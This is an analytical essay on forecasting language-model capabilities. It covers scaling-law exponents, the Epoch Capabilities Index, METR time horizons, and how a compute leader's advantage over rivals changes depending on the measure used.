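In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Owen extrapolated benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a hard subset of BIG-Bench, and typically by 18 points for individual tasks.

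A developer can see further ahead by training a small model directly on the task of interest. Snell, Wallace and colleagues found, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), that this makes the ability appear in weaker models than usual, and that the size of the shift helps predict how strong a model must be to show the ability without special training. In some cases they could tell whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability. The leader in case B has three times its rival's compute, which is within that range. In case C the gap is too large, and the rival might have no warning of what the leader's next model can do.

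More recent work has made the problem look harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed published data and found predictable scaling on only 39% of the tasks. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup, such as measuring loss on a different text, could make a clear trend useless for prediction.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems once loss reached about 0.76. That was 0.15 below GPT-4's loss, about twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but the loss value alone gives no reason to expect research mathematics to begin at that point.

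Nobody had identified 0.76 as a threshold beforehand. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, as saying that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would arrive at which point on OpenAI's axis. The threshold is also specific to OpenAI's private code, so other companies can't tell where their own models fall relative to it. The models at 0.76 had also had a lot of later training, so a model with the same loss but less of that training might not solve the same problems.

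Users sometimes notice a threshold before it shows up in any index. Willison (2026), a software developer, felt that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved only incrementally in late 2025 and yet crossed an "invisible capability line", beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable. This is one programmer's impression, but it fits the scores. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.2 less than 4 points above GPT-5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale.

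### Gains that loss doesn't register

Since 2024, developers have greatly improved models' abilities without changing their loss. The explanation so far covers only abilities that result from lower loss, so it doesn't account for these gains.

The clearest evidence comes from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, which compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the losses and AECI scores below. The last column gives Epoch AI's scores, rounded.

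| Model | Loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller difference, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI's separate calculation puts OpenAI's four models in the same order, so the result doesn't depend on how Anthropic built its index.

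The table also shows roughly how much each route raised scores. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raised o3's score to 22 points above GPT-4o's, with almost no change in loss. By 2026 the second route had raised scores further. GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI scores it at 159, which is 21 points higher.

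The accuracy formula helps explain how this can happen. It assumes that one wrong step means failure, but a model that has learned to check its work can fix the mistake. Suppose that reinforcement learning teaches a model to catch and repair half of its mistakes. By the formula, this would raise its accuracy on the task as much as using 90 times the pretraining compute. If the leader repaired none of its errors, a rival could make up its deficit by repairing 6% of its own in case A and 32% in case C. These figures assume the average exponent of 0.155. On a task like GPT-3's additions, where errors fell much faster with compute, the rival would need to repair a larger share.

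Ivanov tried to measure how much of recent progress comes from outside pretraining. He used 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the log-perplexity of its base model (the model as it stands after pretraining). The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models overall rose by 13.3. The ratio of these rates puts the share of progress from outside pretraining at about 52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

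In this formula, release date stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months except the base model's predictions. Ivanov can't separate these improvements, which include reinforcement learning, better examples for later training, and more reasoning per question. Because the sample has only nineteen models, restricting it, for instance to one developer, could change the estimate more, though 52% stayed within the error bars of every variant he tried. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine, and he isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. It probably doesn't apply exactly, since OpenAI made most of its progress before 2026 with hardly any change in loss.

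Compute still matters, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning use a lot of it. But the exponent of 0.155 describes the returns on only part of a leader's compute. The returns on the rest may be better or worse, and they depend on having a method that works.

The timing of these gains supports that last point. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI scores rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), only OpenAI's models sped up in 2024. Anthropic's sped up in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. Though many people credit this later speedup to AI coding agents helping with research, nostalgebraist suspects that it was the same reinforcement-learning gain reaching Anthropic a year later. If so, OpenAI pulled ahead for a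 while because it had a technique first, and comparing chips would not have revealed the reason.

Later training also spreads its benefits unevenly. Reinforcement learning helps most with what the developer chose to reward, whereas lower loss tends to help a little with everything. When Epoch AI studied whether progress had sped up, it found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible reason is that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks with these limits.

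### When loss sped up and scores did not

The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster around February. But Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a break at that time. Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's main models rose by about 8 points between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, or 13 to 14 points a year, which is almost exactly the trend since 2024.

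Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a research note of 5 December 2026. They think models differ in how well the base model predicts a single token and in how effectively the finished model uses many tokens in a row. A model can get better at the second, and raise its benchmark scores, with little change in the first. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so the indices measure the combined effect. For the total to have stayed on a straight line, gains from using many tokens must have slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up.

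That would be something of a coincidence, and METR treats the idea as a hypothesis, in notes it describes as unfinished and less reviewed than its reports. The main alternative is that the change of tokenizer or the small test set makes the loss series misleading, and that pretraining improved more evenly than the chart shows. The benefits of lower loss may also come with a delay, since developers need time to build later training on a new base model.

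### A lead on the steep part of the curve

A compute leader's advantage on a task depends on where its rival is on that task's curve and how fast the relevant errors fall. The table gives the largest accuracy gap the formula allows in each case. One column uses the average exponent, and the other uses the exponent of 0.9 implied by GPT-3's addition results.

| Case | Compute ratio (k) | Largest gap at α = 0.155 | Largest gap at α = 0.9 |
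|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2 points (36% against 38%) | 13 points (30% against 44%) |
| B | 3 | 6 points (34% against 40%) | 35 points (21% against 56%) |
| C | 12 | 14 points (30% against 44%) | 68 points (8% against 77%) |

Even twelve times the compute never gives the leader a commanding advantage on a task with the average exponent, but on a task with the steeper exponent, the leader's model in case C usually succeeds while each rival's almost always fails. Someone who saw only the second task would conclude that the rivals were hopelessly behind, although they would need the same twelvefold increase in compute to catch up as on any other task.

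The gap closes as both sides move up the curve. In case A, with the exponent at 0.9, the leader stays more than 10 points ahead only while both sides' effective compute grows by a factor of about 5.6. If each year compute triples and algorithms improve by the factor of 1.9 that Patel and Han measured, that growth takes about a year. After that, the rival scores above 60% and the gap keeps closing.

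Mathematics at a loss of 0.76 could be a case of this kind. If the leader has just reached that level, a rival in case A has a loss between 0.77 and 0.81, and for a few months the leader's models might be the only ones that solve open problems. But the rival's model might start solving them sooner if it is trained to reason for longer or to check its proofs. Neither side could have known in advance that 0.76 was the level to aim for.

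These large gaps also appear on only a few tasks at a time, those on the steep part of the curve. Most tasks are either still too hard for both models or already easy for both. On a benchmark of 100 equally weighted tasks, a 68-point gap on one task adds only 0.68 points to the leader's lead in average score.

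## Measuring a lead on scales with no ceiling

Models reach the ceiling of most benchmarks within months or a few years, but their scores keep rising on two scales, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task a model can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Both scores rise with compute, but the same lead can look modest on the ECI and large on the time horizon.

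### How the ECI compares models

The ECI uses a form of item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the gap between them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

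A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, s, sets how quickly scores rise with capability near that point. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. They chose the values that brought the formula's scores as close as possible to the real ones. The method can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models link their tests. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. For example, adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models were 0.84 units apart in the original fit, so one of those units is about 24 points on the index.

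The fit uses no information about compute, yet capability rises in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. Ho and colleagues measured the slope of that line using three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. Doubling compute added about 2.8 ECI points on average, with 2.0 for Llama 3.1 and 3.3 for Llama 2, though each family had only four models.

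The scaling law gives a reason to expect a straight line. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if the error rate on a task falls as a power of compute, the logarithm of the error rate falls linearly with the logarithm of compute. When errors are rare, the ECI formula turns scores into something very close to the logarithm of the error rate, so going from 90% to 99% counts for about as much as going from 99% to 99.9%.

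The line may flatten at the top, though. Epoch AI gives Llama 3.1 scores of 115, 125 and 129 for the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Meta trained all three on the same text, so compute grew in proportion to size. Each doubling of compute added 3.2 points between the first two models and only 1.4 between the last two. Part of the drop may be due to the largest model having too little text for its size, and the smallest model's score is uncertain by several points either way.

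### Points per doubling

The other way to estimate the gain from a doubling of compute is to start from the progress of the best models, which have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. Growth of 4.5-fold is 2.2 doublings a year, so each doubling comes with 6.5 points.

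But algorithms were improving at the same time, and the calculation counts gains from algorithms as gains from chips. Dividing by the doublings of effective compute corrects this. The result then depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that rate vary widely. Patel and Han estimated a factor of 1.9 a year for pretraining. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5, with an interval from about 2 to 37, and Ho and colleagues get 6, with a range from 1 to 50.

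| Yearly gain from algorithms | Points per doubling | Lead in case A | Lead in case B | Lead in case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 6.5 | 3.8 | 10.2 | 23.1 |
| 1.9 times | 4.5 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| 3.5 times | 3.5 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 12.6 |
| 6 times | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 10.6 |

For two rivals who know the same techniques, the first row is too high. It would be close to right only if the leader's extra compute also produced better algorithms and the leader kept them secret. The second row is probably too high as well, because 1.9 leaves out reinforcement learning, which has contributed much of the recent rise in the ECI. The last row agrees with the 2.8 points from the Llama models, but the two aren't independent, because Ho and colleagues used the Llama slope to calculate the factor of 6. About 3 points per doubling is a reasonable central estimate, but it could easily be wrong by a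 third.

At that rate, the leader in case A is about 2 points ahead and the leader in case C about 11. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart, so these leads equal roughly a twelfth and just under half of that gap. The smaller lead would be hard to detect on the ECI, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is nearly 6 points wide.

A model with a 2-point lead could also be worse at the work a particular customer wants. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than expected from their overall capability, and worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

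### How METR measures task length

METR times people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits an S-curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. The formula is the same as the ECI's, except that METR measures difficulty by the time people need instead of inferring it from scores. In METR's results, as Epoch AI lists them, the horizon was about 5 minutes for GPT-4, 2.3 hours for GPT-5 and 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The last figure is very uncertain, with a range from under 2 hours to over 20.

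The horizon has no ceiling because a task can always be longer. If a task has n independent steps and the model fails each with probability ε, its chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to 50% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

A model that fails 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. With a failure rate of 0.5%, it has the same chance on a task of about 139 steps, and with 0.1%, on one of about 693. Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of the task the model can complete at even odds.

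Fogelson and colleagues use this derivation to explain why task length grows as a power of compute. If each step takes a person about the same time, the horizon is proportional to 1/ε. If ε also falls as C^(−α), the horizon grows as C^α. With α at 0.155, tripling compute lengthens the tasks a model can do by only 19%.

### The measured return is larger

Whitfill and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.454, so tripling compute lengthens a model's horizon by 65%. They plotted horizon against training compute for models from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope fitted all the data well, especially after they corrected for models that had too little training text for their size.

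A second estimate combines two results from Ho and colleagues' paper. They found that the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with capability (R² = 0.85), with the horizon doubling every 4.5 ECI points. Together with their average Llama slope, this implies an exponent of 0.62. With the slope for Llama 3.1 alone, the exponent is 0.44, very close to the result from Whitfill and colleagues, who used the same models.

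The table gives the leader's horizon as a multiple of its rival's.

| Case | Step-error derivation (0.155) | Whitfill and colleagues' exponent (0.454) | Exponent by way of the ECI (0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| B | 1.19 | 1.65 | 1.98 |
| C | 1.47 | 3.09 | 4.67 |

If the rivals' models can do 8-hour tasks, the leader's can do tasks of 8.5 to 10 hours in case A and 12 to 37 hours in case C. The range in case C runs from a long day to most of a working week.

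The historical trend rules out an exponent as low as 0.155. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.155, that would have required effective compute to grow about 2,100-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues use estimates of growth in compute and algorithms that multiply to about 16-fold a year.

So at least one assumption in the derivation fails. The derivation assumes that the error on a decisive step falls as slowly as the error on an average token, but GPT-3's arithmetic has already shown that some errors fall much faster. An exponent of 0.454 would require each doubling of compute to cut errors per step by 27% instead of 10%. The derivation also assumes that models never correct their errors. If larger models correct more of their own mistakes, the rate of uncorrected errors will fall faster than the rate at which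 they make errors.

A third possibility is that longer tasks also have harder steps, each of which takes a person more time. This would lengthen the horizon even if models improved slowly. But it would explain the whole gap only if human time grew roughly as the cube of the number of steps, so that a task with ten times as many steps took a person a thousand times as long. Harder steps probably explain some of the gap, and faster-falling errors and self-correction probably explain more.

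The exponent may also be lower for today's best models than for the ones in the study. When Whitfill and colleagues let the exponent vary, it fell as compute rose. Even with a constant exponent, they expect slower growth in compute to considerably delay AI's ability to do long tasks. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, they estimate that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. Their model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments and not on researchers' labour, so it excludes a takeoff in which AI systems do the research.

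### Breaks in the trend

Progress has not been steady, which makes a fixed number of points per doubling harder to defend. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the best ECI scores from late 2021 to late 2025 and found a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the speedup is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% in October 2024. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, each doubling of raw compute corresponded to 3.8 ECI points before the April break and 7.1 after it.

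The obvious explanation for the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models. In a later report, Epoch AI found that they brought a one-off jump in scores as well as a faster trend. Epoch couldn't isolate the cause because heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of one another. The three measures that accelerated also emphasize programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

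Anthropic's later speedup was a separate break, and its cause is also disputed. Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's best models rose by about 13 points a year from June 2024 to August 2025, and by 21 points a year from then until June 2026. Over the same period, the best score from any company rose steadily by 14 points a year, so the second break changed which company was ahead more than it changed how fast the best score rose.

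Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the 2024 break might come from the tests. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning that the new models were built for. METR's task suite has a similar divide, since roughly the shortest quarter of its tasks are single software actions and most of the rest are multi-step jobs. Progress appears to speed up just as models move from the first kind to the second. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with no such divide, showed no acceleration.

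Lewis admits that this evidence is far from conclusive. The ECI formula is supposed to correct for differences in slope, and Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. But there are other reasons to be cautious about the break. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data that contained none, it produced a false detection 38% of the time.

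Two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the trend. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, using about 18% more training compute. On METR's tasks, R1's horizon was 27 minutes against V3's 18, an increase of 46%, where an exponent of 0.454 would predict 8%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports the view that some of the acceleration was real and that it came more from a new method than from extra compute. If so, 7.1 points per doubling is a poor guide to how much the next doubling will add.

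### Whether a lead is small or large

Lewis also has a more basic objection, which applies even if the trends are real. To call a lead "small" in general, we would need a scale on which one point is always the same increase in capability, just as one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for capability.

The spacing between models in the ECI depends on the S-curve that Epoch AI chose. Other curves fit the scores about as well but would space the models somewhat differently. Lewis considers this a minor problem because the overall picture would be similar. The larger problem is that even a perfect scale of performance on benchmark questions would not be a scale of the underlying ability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are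 50% better.

Time horizons do have a real zero and equal units, because they are measured in hours, but capability is probably not proportional to them. METR's figure went from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what people mean by capability, because people also take exponentially longer as problems get harder for them.

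In Case C, the lead from a twelvefold advantage in compute sounds slight when given as 11 points on the ECI, where the best models score around 160, but enormous when given as the ability to do tasks three times as long. Calling 11 points "7% better" doesn't resolve this, because the ECI's zero is arbitrary.

The best reply is to ask what the lead changes for a particular use instead of seeking a general answer. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work at regular intervals and wants each stretch to be right. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with tolerable risk.

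Suppose the first engineer checks after each hour of work, and the rivals' models have an 8-hour horizon. If steps are independent, a rival's model gets an hour of work right 92% of the time. In case C, using the exponent of 0.454, the leader's model gets it right 97% of the time, and the second engineer can hand over 25-hour tasks instead of 8-hour ones. The lead helps the first engineer modestly but could change how the second organises a whole project. In case A, the first engineer's success rate would be 93% instead of 92%, and the second could hand over 9.6-hour tasks instead of 8-hour ones.

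These figures are testable predictions about success on stated tasks, and none of them requires equal intervals of capability. The ECI supports predictions of the same kind. If a rival scores 50% on a benchmark, a model 11 points ahead should score about 61% if the benchmark's slope is 1 and about 80% if the slope is 3.

Money is another possible common unit, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates one capability number per model from many benchmarks and uses it to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. Changing the zero or the unit of the capability scale doesn't affect the index, but those are the arbitrary choices that matter least. Stretching one part of the scale relative to another could still change the result, and Lewis objects to that freedom. Prices also cover only the uses people pay for, and a lead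 in weapons research or in influence over a government has no market price.

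## Whether a lead bought with compute shrinks over time

The leads calculated so far apply to a single date. Over time, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, which helps followers as well as leaders. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget, including the leader's, buys a better model each year. They conclude that the biggest investors can stay ahead unless performance has an upper limit, in which case the others gradually catch up.

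Loss has such a limit, because no model can get below the irreducible part, L₀. A lead in loss could therefore shrink even while the leader's compute advantage keeps growing.

### A fixed budget against a growing one

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, turned this idea into a calculation. Two developers each start by spending $1,000 on a model, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. The small developer never spends more than that. The large one multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. As Thompson's slides, also titled *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, explain, both can use the newest chips, for instance by renting them, and the newest algorithms. The calculation uses three yearly growth factors:

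- compute per dollar, g_h = 1.4
- efficiency of algorithms, g_a = 2.8
- the large developer's investment, g_i = 3.57, which is the historical fivefold growth in training compute divided by 1.4

The small developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the large one's grows 14-fold. When we put both into the scaling law and subtract, L₀ cancels, and the gap in loss after t years is

gap = A × C₀^(−α) × [(g_h × g_a)^(−αt) − (g_h × g_a × g_i)^(−αt)]

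C₀ is the compute both started with. With the paper's values, A = 1,070 and α = 0.155, both developers begin with a reducible loss of 0.85. The formula then gives these results:

| Year | Large developer's spending | Compute ratio | Reducible loss, small developer | Reducible loss, large developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
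| 3.3 | $70,000 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The large developer removes 34% of its reducible loss each year, and the small one removes 19%. Both start with the same amount, so the gap between them opens quickly. After 3.3 years the large developer has only about half as much left as the small one, and the two are removing loss at the same absolute rate. From then on the gap shrinks, even though the large developer has 99% of their combined compute.

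Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln[ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_a)] / (α × ln g_i)

The peak comes at 3.3 years with α at 0.155. With the 2020 exponent of 0.057, it comes at 9.1 years, a figure the paper gives as about 10. Other plausible growth rates move the peak less than the exponent does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 for the yearly gain from algorithms, and across that range the peak moves from 4.1 years to 2.4.

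Time is counted from when a given budget was last enough to train a leading model, which for $1,000 was about 2017. GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so a developer that had spent that much on every model since should have been furthest behind in the early or middle 2020s.

The gap between the two developers shrinks only when we measure it in loss, and it grows when we measure it in years. The logarithm of the large developer's effective compute grows 1.93 times as fast, so the small developer needs 1.93 times as long to reach any given level. It matches the large developer's year-5 model in year 9.7 and the year-10 model in year 19.3, so the delay grows from 4.7 years to 9.3.

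### Evidence from benchmarks and prices

Loss may not be what people care about, so Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also converted it into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, using an S-curve fitted to real models' scores. The two developers' scores start close together, move apart and then converge. If a task requires two to five correct answers in a row, the large developer's lead lasts longer but its peak is lower. The lower peak is partly an artefact of the fitted curve, which tops out at 80% because no model in their data scored higher. A model that gets 80% of single questions right gets five in a row right only 33% of the time.

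They also calculated how much text an ideal judge, who sees the probabilities that both models give to each token, would need to be 95% sure which model predicts better. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which gives 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years, and about 220, or a paragraph or two, after twenty. Models can therefore remain different for a long time while they converge, though a human reader would need far more text to tell which predicts better.

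The gap closes much faster for people who only run models and don't train them. By the slowest estimate available to Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, the price of a given level of performance was falling ninefold a year. They take this to mean that a fixed budget per token runs a model nine times as large each year. Because compute-optimal training takes compute in proportion to the square of model size, this is equivalent to 81 times the training compute, before counting better training methods. The large developer's effective compute grows only 14-fold, so the user can eventually afford the best model, provided the leader sells or releases it.

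Real prices gave some support for this. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly closed in on the best model at any price. But the gap was widest in 2023 and 2024, which isn't when the training calculation predicts. Exam scores also have to converge as they approach the maximum.

The evidence on training budgets was weaker still. Since developers rarely disclose training compute, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used parameter counts instead, which are available only for open models. On this measure the gap between small models and the best ones seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. They estimated that models with 7 billion parameters were last at the frontier around 2023. By their formula the gap for those models should peak near 2027, so a gap that was still growing in 2025 is consistent with it. Parameter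 count is also a poor guide to compute, because developers now train small models on much more text, or on the outputs of larger models.

Later price data suggest that a user with a fixed budget gets better models each year, but does not necessarily get closer to the best one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. At these rates, a task that costs $1 with this year's best model may cost 10 to 20 cents to do to the same standard next year, but running it on next year's best model may cost $3 to $18. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions,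 about half of the measured progress came with higher spending per run.

Large developers also seem to catch up with one another skill by skill. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that when a developer replaces a model, the new one improves most in the areas where the old one lagged. A stronger rival made no detectable difference after controlling for the old model's own score. The study can't identify the cause of this pattern. Diminishing returns would produce it, but so could chance, because a model that scores unusually badly on one test tends to be followed by one that does better.

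### Which measures converge

Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes all three authors of the original model, later showed that its conclusion depends on the measure. They consider any measure of performance, P(C), that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises. One developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year and another's by a larger factor, b, with both above 1. They call the measure "meek" if

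P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t increases

for every such a and b and every starting point C₀. If the gap doesn't always vanish, the measure is "mighty". A mighty measure doesn't have to show a growing gap, since a gap that settles at a constant size also counts.

The first theorem is that every measure with an upper limit is meek. If a measure has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows, it must approach some ceiling. Both developers' compute grows without end, so both scores approach the same ceiling and the gap between them shrinks toward zero, even if one score rises much faster than the other. The theorem covers benchmarks scored from 0 to 100, and it also covers loss, which has a floor.

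For measures without a limit, the dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A measure that grows more slowly than this is meek, and any other is mighty. (The theorem excludes measures whose growth, plotted against log log C, keeps speeding up and slowing down forever.) The two developers above show why the line falls there. The natural logarithm of compute rises by 2.64 a year for the large developer and 1.37 for the small one, so in the long run the large developer's logarithm is 1.93 times the small one's. Taking the logarithm again turns this fixed ratio into a fixed difference of ln 1.93, or 0.66, so the gap on a log log scale neither vanishes nor keeps growing.

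Very few measures used in practice grow that slowly. Going from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP, which would take the large developer 17 years, adds only 0.69 to log log C. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises much faster, roughly with log C. At 3 points per doubling, the large developer's lead would widen by about 5.5 points every year, even while its lead in loss was shrinking.

### One ability with opposite verdicts

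The same ability often has both a meek measure and a mighty one. In games, a player's win rate can't exceed 100%, but its playing strength may have no limit. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating players, gives each a strength, and a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two players' strengths. Suppose two chess programs have strengths of 100 and 1,000, and a human champion has a strength of 1. The programs beat the champion 99.0% and 99.9% of the time, which is nearly the same. But the second program is ten times as strong as the first and wins 91% of the games between them. Anyone who only wants to beat humans can use a chess program on a cheap phone, as Fogelson and colleagues point out, but that doesn't help against an opponent with the stronger program.

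A lead can also shrink when measured by error rate but grow when measured by task length. Models that fail on 1% and 0.1% of steps are 0.9 percentage points apart, and the tasks they have even odds of completing are 69 and 693 steps long, as calculated earlier. If the first model improves to 0.1% and the second to 0.001%, the gap in error rate shrinks to about 0.1 points, but the task lengths grow to 693 and about 69,000 steps.

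Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizon, stressing that their results are stylised and not forecasts. They assume that two developers are level at GPT-4 in March 2023. The frontier developer's horizon then doubles every seven months, while the other developer's spending stays fixed, so it moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. By their formula, at the start of 2035 the frontier model completes practically all four-hour tasks and the other completes 97% of them. However, the frontier model's time horizon is about 60 working years, compared with five and a half working weeks for the other. A customer with four-hour tasks would see no reason to pay for the frontier model, but one with a year-long project would need it.

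The choice of measure also matters for harm. The rate at which a model misbehaves on a test can't exceed 100%, but the damage from each incident may keep growing as models become more capable.

### When both sides keep their share of compute

In both papers, the large developer's compute outgrows the small one's without limit. If a leader instead holds 60% of the world's compute year after year, its rivals' compute grows as fast as its own, and the ratio k stays the same. Neither paper covers this case, so the derivation here is new, using the formulas already given.

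Let the rival have effective compute C and the leader k × C, with C growing over time. The gap in loss is

A × C^(−α) − A × (k × C)^(−α) = A × C^(−α) × (1 − k^(−α))

The bracket at the end is constant, and C^(−α) falls as C grows. The gap therefore shrinks from the start, with no initial rise. A lead on a logarithmic scale depends only on k, as with the invented test that gained 10 points per doubling, so on a scale that gains m points per doubling it stays at m × log₂ k. For a measure that grows as C^β, such as the time horizon, the ratio of leader to rival is

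(k × C)^β / C^β = k^β

This is constant too, so the difference in hours grows along with the horizon itself.

How fast the loss gap shrinks depends on how fast both sides grow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute for the largest training runs grows about tenfold a year. This is the product of yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, rounded down. If both sides grow at that rate and α is 0.155, the loss gap shrinks by 30% a year. In the table, the rival starts with a model like Chinchilla, each doubling of compute adds 3 ECI points, and the time-horizon exponent is 0.454.

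| Case | Loss gap at the start | Loss gap after five years | ECI lead throughout | Ratio of time horizons throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.015 | 0.003 | 1.8 points | 1.2 |
| B | 0.039 | 0.007 | 4.8 points | 1.6 |
| C | 0.080 | 0.013 | 10.8 points | 3.1 |

In case A, if the rival's horizon starts at 8 hours, the leader's is 1.6 hours longer. Five years later the rival's horizon is about 1,500 hours and the leader's is about 300 hours longer, but the ratio between them is the same.

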